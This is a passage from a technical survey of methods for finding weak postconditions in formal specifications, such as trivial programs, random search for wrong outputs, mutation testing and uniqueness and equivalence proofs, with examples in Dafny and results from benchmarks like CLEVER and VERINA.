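Human readers may respond differently, but Siu and colleagues also recommend changing the task by asking people which of several specifications is valid, instead of whether a particular one is, so that "yes" is no longer the easy answer. They also suggest showing example runs next to the specification. For training, they point to auditors, quality-assurance staff and lawyers, whose work involves finding ways to break rules, whereas formal-methods courses mostly teach people to write them.

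## Checks that expose a weak postcondition

To find the gap in a weak postcondition, someone needs a wrong output that passes. Seven kinds of check can supply one or provide evidence that none exists. Depending on the check, a person needs the specification alone, a few known answers, a working program or a second specification. The examples below use the input [2, 1, 1], whose right answer is [1, 1, 2], and this postcondition:

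```
predicate SortSpec(a: seq<int>, b: seq<int>)
{
  forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
}
```

### Try trivial programs

The easiest check, which needs only the specification, is to replace the method's body with one that does no work and run the verifier. Bodies worth trying are those that return a constant, an empty result, or the input, and, if the method can report errors, one that always reports an error. If the verifier accepts any of them, the postcondition is weak, unless the right program is that simple. Gerhart and Yelowitz's absurd program test from 1976 uses the same idea without a fixed list of bodies.

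It is worth trying several bodies because they catch different gaps:

| Clauses | Return the empty list | Return a 0 for each input element | Return the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordered | passes | passes | fails |
| ordered, same length | fails | passes | fails |
| permutation | fails | fails | passes |
| ordered, same length, same set of values | fails | fails | fails |

The postcondition in the bottom row rejects all three programs but is still weak, because it accepts [1, 2, 2] for [2, 1, 1]. A program that meets it has to do part of the task, so it won't be on a list of trivial programs. A rejection can also mean only that the verifier could not complete the proof without help.

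*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of tools for testing Dafny specifications and applies them to six open-source verified systems. The specification of one system, an encryption library from Amazon, accepted versions of `Encrypt` and `Decrypt` that return a zero byte whatever the input. The specification of another, the file server daisy-nfsd, accepted versions of two operations that always return an error, a weakness the server's developers already knew about.

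One of the tools checks which inputs and outputs the postconditions mention, without running the verifier. It raises a high-severity flag if they mention no input or no output, a medium one if they cover only part of the output, and a low one if they use only part of the input. `SortSpec` would get a high-severity flag because its body never uses `a`.

Goldweber and colleagues used this tool to find five faults in three of the systems, including the two in the encryption library. Only one of the five had a high-severity flag. The other four involved results with many fields, where the postconditions covered only some of them, and each took less than an hour to confirm. Like the naming check for Dafny programs, the tool checks only which names appear. It would not flag the deduplicating sort's postcondition, which accepts an empty list, because it mentions both the input and the result.

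### Test wrong outputs

If a person knows the right answer for a few inputs, a program can search for other answers that the postcondition accepts. Feng and colleagues built this search into LeetProof, a system in which a language model writes a specification, a program and a proof. The model also writes about ten test cases, each with an input and its expected answer. LeetProof then runs three checks on each test case:

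- The precondition accepts the input.
- The postcondition accepts the expected answer.
- The postcondition accepts no other answer.

`SortSpec` passes the first two checks for [2, 1, 1]. In the third, a testing library generates random lists and soon finds another ordered list, such as the empty list. LeetProof returns this counterexample to the model, which revises the specification. The same check exposed the one-way implication in the draft specification for rotated arrays.

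Random lists are less useful when the postcondition is only slightly too weak. If it also requires the right length and the right set of values, the only wrong answer left is [1, 2, 2], which a random search may never produce. LeetProof therefore also tries small changes to the right answer. It flips Booleans, shifts numbers slightly, and changes, deletes or inserts elements of a list. Changing the second 1 in [1, 1, 2] to a 2 gives [1, 2, 2] in one step. But the test case has to contain a repeated number, because for lists without repeats this postcondition accepts only the right answer.

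The search also has to determine whether each candidate satisfies the postcondition. A single counterexample refutes a "for all" statement, but refuting a "there exists" statement requires ruling out every case. Feng and colleagues extended the testing library to look for a limit in the formula, such as `i < arr.size`, and try every value below it. This covers many statements about arrays, but not every "there exists" statement.

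Feng and colleagues ran the three checks on the reference specifications of *CLEVER* and VERINA, using the benchmarks' own test cases and no language model. The search took less than a day on a laptop and found 18 problems in *CLEVER* and 13 in VERINA. Equivalence proofs brought the VERINA total to 16.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Problems | Weak postconditions | Other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 189 | 16 (8.5%) | 12 | 4 incorrect postconditions |
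| *CLEVER* | 161 | 18 (11.2%) | 16 | 1 possibly incorrect specification, 1 faulty program |

The *CLEVER* team acknowledged all 18 problems, and the VERINA team acknowledged and fixed 15 of its 16. At least roughly 10% of the references were therefore defective. The later audit by Sosso and colleagues found 80 faulty references in *CLEVER*, about 32 of them weak. The 18 problems do not include the palindrome reference that a function can satisfy by always returning false, even though the result is Boolean and there was only one other answer to try.

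The method is less effective against specifications that are too strict. Seven of the specifications that LeetProof's model wrote for VERINA were wrong or too strict but had passed a review by another language model. The tests caught two. Three of the other five were wrong only in unusual cases. For example, one specification applied an input limit to the output as well, and no test case broke that unwanted rule.

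### Prove facts about particular outputs

*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) describes symbolic testing, which uses a verifier to prove what a random search only samples. For each test case, symbolic testing replaces the method's body with code that returns the expected answer for that one input, and the verifier has to accept it. It then replaces the answer with up to five altered ones. The postcondition's completeness score is the share of altered answers that fail verification.

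In Dafny, a lemma can test a single output:

```
lemma RejectsLostElement()
  ensures !SortSpec([2, 1, 1], [1, 2])
{ }
```

Dafny cannot prove this lemma, but that might only mean the proof needs extra lines. Goldweber and colleagues, who use lemmas of this form, recommend first deleting the `!`. If Dafny proves the new version, the postcondition accepts the wrong output. They wrote 70 lemmas to test versions of five small specifications with planted faults, and exposed every fault. Of the 70 lemmas, 21 needed extra proof lines, 1.7 on average.

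Lahiri instead counts every failed proof as a rejection. The argument is that the verifier has already proved the statement for the right answer, and the new statement differs only in a constant, so the proof is unlikely to fail because it is too difficult. When a proof does fail for that reason, the score is too high.

Lahiri applied the test to 64 Dafny specifications that people had already labeled as wrong, weak or strong. The scores mostly agreed with the labels, but at least three of the "strong" specifications were weak. One was for a method that finds the elements two lists share. Its postcondition required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats, but did not require the result to include every shared element. When the correct answer was [4, 5], the postcondition also accepted [4] and [5], and it scored 0.6. The test also exposed mistakes in the test cases,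 such as one that gave 25 as the cube of 5.

The score depends heavily on how the test alters the answers. Lahiri's prototype alters a list by dropping or inserting an element, which always changes its length. A sorting postcondition that required only that the list be in order and have the right length would reject every altered list and get a perfect score, even though a program could satisfy it by returning all zeros.

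Some of these proofs also take a lot of computation. To show that 97 is prime, for example, the verifier may have to check every smaller number. Feng and colleagues tried symbolic testing in Lean but switched to random search because even simple proofs required too much computation.

An ordinary test can work in the same way if the verifier checks it:

```
method TestSort()
{
  var b := Sort([2, 1, 1]);
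  assert b == [1, 1, 2];
}
```

Dafny ignores the body of `Sort` here. It can prove the assertion only if the postcondition excludes every other answer for this input, so the ordering clause alone is not enough. A successful proof rules out all other answers for [2, 1, 1], whereas a random search that finds none may have missed one.

In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) gave language models 110 Dafny programs that had such tests but no specifications. For 98.2% of the programs, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced specifications and proofs that Dafny accepted along with the tests. The researchers compared the specifications with ones written by experts and found that 106 of the 110 were equivalent. None of the other four had a weak postcondition; one had a postcondition that was too strict, and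 three had preconditions that allowed inputs the description excluded.

The tests directly rejected few weak postconditions. In seven of Claude's 165 failed attempts, Dafny verified the method's body but the tests failed because a postcondition was weak or missing. However, the models could see the assertions while writing, which may have prevented other weak postconditions.

Tests of this kind can also allow for several right answers. If a search looks for 3 in [3, 2, 1, 3], it may return position 0 or position 3, and the test asserts that the result is one of the two. Faria and colleagues add a second type of test, which asserts that the result is 0 and should fail. If Dafny can prove it, the postcondition has wrongly excluded position 3. These extra tests gave Claude enough information to correct all four specifications that differed from the experts' versions.

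### Change the program

Mutation testing starts from a working program that the verifier has accepted. A tool makes a small change to the program and runs the verifier again. For example, if an insertion sort moves larger elements to the right but no longer writes the saved element into the gap, it turns [2, 1, 1] into [2, 2, 2]. This list is ordered, so the mutant can still pass. If it does, that suggests the postcondition is missing a permutation clause. Ji used the same method to find the missing clause about sequence numbers in Diem.

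A benchmark can turn this check into a score. *POSTCONDBENCH* counts a set of postconditions as complete only if it accepts the original method on every test and rejects every mutant. FormalBench, a benchmark for Java specifications, instead reports the share of mutants that fail verification. Misu and colleagues show how that share can mislead, using 33 mutants of the method that swaps the case of a letter:

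| Specification | Share of mutants that fail verification |
|---|---|
| `ensures true` | 0.09 |
| the weak specification a language model wrote | 0.36 |
| an exact postcondition for every case | 0.94 |

The scores rank the postconditions correctly, but the lowest score is too high and the highest is too low. A postcondition that excludes nothing should score 0, but it scores 0.09 because OpenJML could not prove a range check in some of the mutants, and the score counts any failure as a detection. The exact postcondition should score 1, but it scores less because two of the 33 mutants behave exactly like the original method, so no correct postcondition can reject them.

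The score also gives little help with repairs. Removing the overly strict precondition from the model's specification fixes half the problem but raises the score only from 0.36 to 0.39. Even that increase comes from another unproved range check.

On a sample of 55 specifications, a postcondition rejected the mutant in only 27% of the detections. Another 32% were timeouts, and 40% were other failures in the changed code. The score still correlated well with people's ratings of completeness (0.72), so it is more useful for ranking specifications than for deciding whether one is good enough.

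Misu and colleagues' own tool, Spec-Harness, alters outputs instead of programs, as Lahiri's test does. For each output, it uses OpenJML to try to prove that the specification accepts it and, separately, that the specification rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, the output doesn't count. Spec-Harness scores the precondition and postcondition separately, each for correctness and completeness. `ensures true` gets 1 for correctness and 0 for completeness, so an author can see which clause to repair and whether to strengthen or weaken it.

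Spec-Harness evaluated 14,934 specifications that OpenJML had verified. The postcondition scored at least 0.75 for correctness in 65.2% of them, but for completeness in only 40.1%, and for both in 35.6%. There was no postcondition in 22.7% of the specifications.

The contrast was greatest for Houdini, an older tool that generates many possible clauses from templates and deletes those the verifier refutes. Its specifications verified for 94% of the tasks in one benchmark, but its postconditions reached 0.75 on both scores for only 2%. A verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory ones accumulated. Among Houdini's verified specifications with a postcondition, 90.7% had a precondition that rejected every valid input.

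Spec-Harness also makes errors. Two experienced Java programmers judged 100 specifications, and Spec-Harness's verdict on the postcondition matched their overall judgment for 67 of them. On the 55 specifications that could be given both a completeness score and a mutation score, Spec-Harness's completeness score agreed less closely with the programmers' ratings (0.45) than the mutation score did.

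Using it as feedback for coding agents improved results on tests the agents had not seen. On one benchmark, the share of tasks for which Codex wrote a verified specification with a good postcondition rose from 60% to 75%. Claude Code improved from 52% to 62%, but the share of its specifications that verified fell from 86% to 74%, since stronger postconditions are harder to prove.

### Change the specification

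Goldweber and colleagues keep the program and change the specification. Their tool needs a verified program and its proof. It makes one small change to the specification, such as replacing `<=` with `==`, and then applies three filters:

1. If the new specification is equivalent to the old one or weaker, the tool discards it, because the program is certain to meet it.
2. If the change makes the specification vacuous, the tool discards it too.
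3. The tool runs the whole proof again and keeps the new specification only if the proof succeeds.

If a program still satisfies a strengthened version of its specification, the stronger version excludes some behavior that the original allows but the program never shows. A person then decides whether the original should allow that behavior. Suppose a specification for sorting a list `a` into a list `b` contains the clause `|b| <= |a|`. A correct sort also satisfies the stronger clause `|b| == |a|`. The original clause is clearly a mistake because it allows the output to have missing elements.

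This method can only modify existing expressions, so it cannot add the permutation clause missing from `SortSpec`. In one of Goldweber and colleagues' experiments with a deliberately faulty sorting specification, no changed version of the specification survived when the program was a correct sort, but one survived when the program was wrong.

Altogether, the *IronSpec* tools led to ten faults in the six verified systems, and the systems' developers confirmed them all.

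| What gave the first hint | Faults | Where |
|---|---|---|
| inputs or outputs that the postconditions do not mention | 5 | a solver for logic problems (2), a specification of Ethereum 2.0 (1), Amazon's encryption library (2) |
| lemmas about particular outputs | 3 | QBFT, a protocol that lets computers agree on the next block of a blockchain |
| changed specifications that the program still met | 2 | a protocol for Ethereum validators (1), daisy-nfsd (1) |

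The three faults in QBFT hid one another. The protocol should work even if some computers are malicious, so its specification describes what an attacker can do. One fault was an overly strict condition that stopped the attacker from forwarding certain signed approvals. The other two were conditions too weak to stop a computer from sending approvals it had never received. When the researchers fixed the strict condition, the safety proof failed, and they constructed an example in which the protocol was unsafe.

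Changing the specifications of all the systems and test examples produced 61 survivors, of which 13 were false alarms. Machine time depended mainly on how long the original proof took. Daisy-nfsd took less than five minutes per operation, and a person then needed one or two hours to understand the result and confirm the fault. For the two blockchain protocols, testing one part of the specification took between 80 minutes and a little over three hours on 21 servers.

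### Prove that the output is fixed

A uniqueness proof covers every input and output at once, and it needs neither test cases nor a program. If P is the precondition and Q the postcondition, the statement to prove is:

$$\forall x, y, z.\; P(x) \land Q(x, y) \land Q(x, z) \rightarrow y = z$$

In Dafny, a simple way to express this is to call the method twice:

```
method CallTwice(a: seq<int>)
{
  var b := Sort(a);
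  var c := Sort(a);
  assert b == c;
}
```

With only the ordering clause, Dafny can prove only that `b` and `c` are ordered. One could be the empty list and the other [0], so the assertion fails. With the permutation clause the assertion is true, but its proof works through the list one element at a time, and Dafny may need help to find it. *SpecAgent* (2026), a system that writes specifications for C programs, uses the same test on specifications that have already passed verification. In Dafny, the test works only for methods, because two calls to a `function` with the same input return equal results by definition, so the assertion would succeed even under `ensures true`.

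A failed proof is again hard to interpret. According to Feng and colleagues, an earlier system called ATLAS tried a similar test in Dafny, but the solver often could not complete the proofs. In *DafnyCert*, Silva and colleagues avoid this difficulty by proving that a postcondition is weak, using two accepted programs and an input on which their results differ. They assume that each program always returns the same output for the same input, because a single randomized program could return both results.

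A successful proof shows only that each input has at most one acceptable output. There could be none, or the one output could be wrong. For example, the proof succeeds for the postcondition that mistakenly requires the sum of two numbers instead of the larger one.

More often, the test raises a false alarm because the specifier left the output open on purpose. When a program sorts the records (2, x), (1, y) and (1, z) by number and ties don't matter, the orders "y, z, x" and "z, y, x" are both right, so the uniqueness statement is false even though nothing is wrong with the specification. Lahiri rejects uniqueness as a general measure of completeness partly for this reason. The method that finds shared elements could return either [4, 5] or [5, 4]. Uniqueness also gives only a yes or no, so a specification with one small gap gets the same result as `ensures true`.

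The repair is to replace equality with an equivalence relation, written ~, that treats interchangeable outputs as the same:

$$\forall x, y, z.\; P(x) \land Q(x, y) \land Q(x, z) \rightarrow y \sim z$$

For the records, y ~ z could mean that the two lists contain the same records and have the same numbers in the same order. For the shared elements, it could mean that the two lists contain the same number of copies of each element. The first relation treats the lists y, z, x and z, y, x as equivalent but distinguishes both from a list that has lost a record.

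The relation must not group a right output with a wrong one. If it meets this condition, and the postcondition accepts at least one right output for each input, then a successful proof shows that the postcondition is complete, because every accepted output is equivalent to a right one and is therefore right.

If the relation is too broad, the check becomes useless. For a phone book, a relation that compared only the names would make a correct list equivalent to one with the telephone numbers mixed up. A relation can therefore be too weak in the same way as a postcondition.

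Some tasks have no useful relation between two outputs. One *CLEVER* task asks for a number at which a polynomial is zero, and the reference accepts any number at which the polynomial's value is within 0.000001 of zero. Numbers that are far apart can all meet this condition. The natural relation is that both outputs bring the polynomial close enough to zero, which only repeats the postcondition.

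Requiring uniqueness also gives an author a reason to rule out valid outputs. Two of the specifications LeetProof produced for VERINA were too strict because they added rules the task did not contain, such as how to break ties. Feng and colleagues attribute this to a preference for specifications that allow only one answer.

### Prove equivalence with another specification

The last check compares the specification with another that someone wrote independently from the same description. If P₁ and Q₁ are the precondition and postcondition of one, and P₂ and Q₂ those of the other, the statements to prove are:

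$$\forall x.\; P_1(x) \leftrightarrow P_2(x)$$

$$\forall x, y.\; P_1(x) \rightarrow (Q_1(x, y) \leftrightarrow Q_2(x, y))$$

Suppose a second author specifies a sort by requiring the output to be ordered and to contain each number as often as the input does. The second statement then fails for the input [2, 1, 1] and the output [], which only `SortSpec` accepts. The disagreement doesn't show which specification is wrong, so a person has to decide. If the second author had also forgotten the permutation clause, the proof would succeed.

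Feng and colleagues compared LeetProof's specifications with the reference specifications for 188 VERINA tasks. The two were equivalent for 150 tasks. Of the 38 disagreements, 16 came from faults in the references and only 5 from LeetProof specifications that were wrong or too strict. The other 17 came from harmless differences in preconditions or from task descriptions with several reasonable readings.

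*CLEVER* uses equivalence to score specifications written by models, but its theorem requires only that the same programs meet both specifications, so it also holds when no program can meet either one. Consider two faulty specifications for sorting:

- The output is a permutation of the input in strictly ascending order.
- The output is a permutation of the input in strictly descending order.

Neither specification allows any output for the input [1, 1], since two equal numbers can't be in strictly ascending or strictly descending order. *CLEVER*'s theorem is therefore true, although one specifies an ascending sort and the other a descending one. Comparing them separately for each input and output reveals the difference, because for [2, 1] the first accepts only [1, 2] and the second only [2, 1].

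The other repair that Sosso and colleagues suggest, a program that provably meets each specification, works for a different reason. Suppose a program meets both specifications on every input, but for some input the first specification accepts an output that the second rejects. If the program is changed to return that output for that input, it meets only the first specification, so the two specifications correctly fail *CLEVER*'s test. This argument assumes that each specification checks the output for one input at a time.

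Requiring equivalence to a reference specification also penalizes legitimate differences. In 13 *CLEVER* tasks, Claude's specification and the reference followed different but defensible readings of the task. Asking Claude for every reasonable reading helped little. Of the 290 specifications it wrote for 105 tasks, 15 matched the reference.

Writing the second specification also takes time, about 40 minutes for each *CLEVER* reference, including review. The benchmark's example equivalence proofs were 29 to 82 lines long, and such proofs were initially harder for models than proofs about programs. AI provers have since made them easier, but the equivalence proofs for VERINA still took about eight hours, while the random search found 13 of the 16 problems in nine minutes.

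### Costs and blind spots

The table compares the checks by what a person has to supply and by the mistakes each is likely to miss.

| Check | What a person supplies | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| trivial programs | a few short bodies | one verifier run for each | postconditions that require some work |
| random search for wrong outputs | right answers for some inputs | minutes for a whole benchmark | gaps that the test inputs do not reach |
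| proofs about particular outputs | right answers, and sometimes help with proofs | low in Dafny, high in Lean | the same gaps |
| changes to the program | a verified program, and a judgment on each survivor | one verifier run for each mutant | faults unlike any of the mutants |
| changes to the specification | a verified program, and a judgment on each survivor | minutes to hours | missing clauses |
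| uniqueness | a decision about which outputs are interchangeable | often a difficult proof | a single wrong answer |
| equivalence | a second specification, and a judgment on each disagreement | about 40 minutes of writing and review, and a proof | mistakes that both authors made |

The first two checks are quick enough to run on every specification before anyone writes a program. The mutation checks need a verified program. The equivalence check makes most sense where a mistake would be serious, or where a language model can write the second specification.

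All of these checks depend on somebody's idea of a right answer. They also test only what the specification covers, so none of them would reveal that a sort takes hours on a long list or copies customers' names into a public log.

These checks can miss a requirement about the output itself if nobody has thought of it. Suppose a company wants its customers sorted by name, and the specification requires the output to be a permutation of the input, in the programming language's standard text order. Many languages put all capital letters before all lowercase ones, so "de Vries" comes after "Zhang". The specification rejects every trivial program and every altered output, and it allows exactly one list for each input. If all the names in the tests begin with a capital letter, the tests pass. A second author who uses the same order will write an equivalent specification, so the mistake may remain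 until someone looks for de Vries under D.
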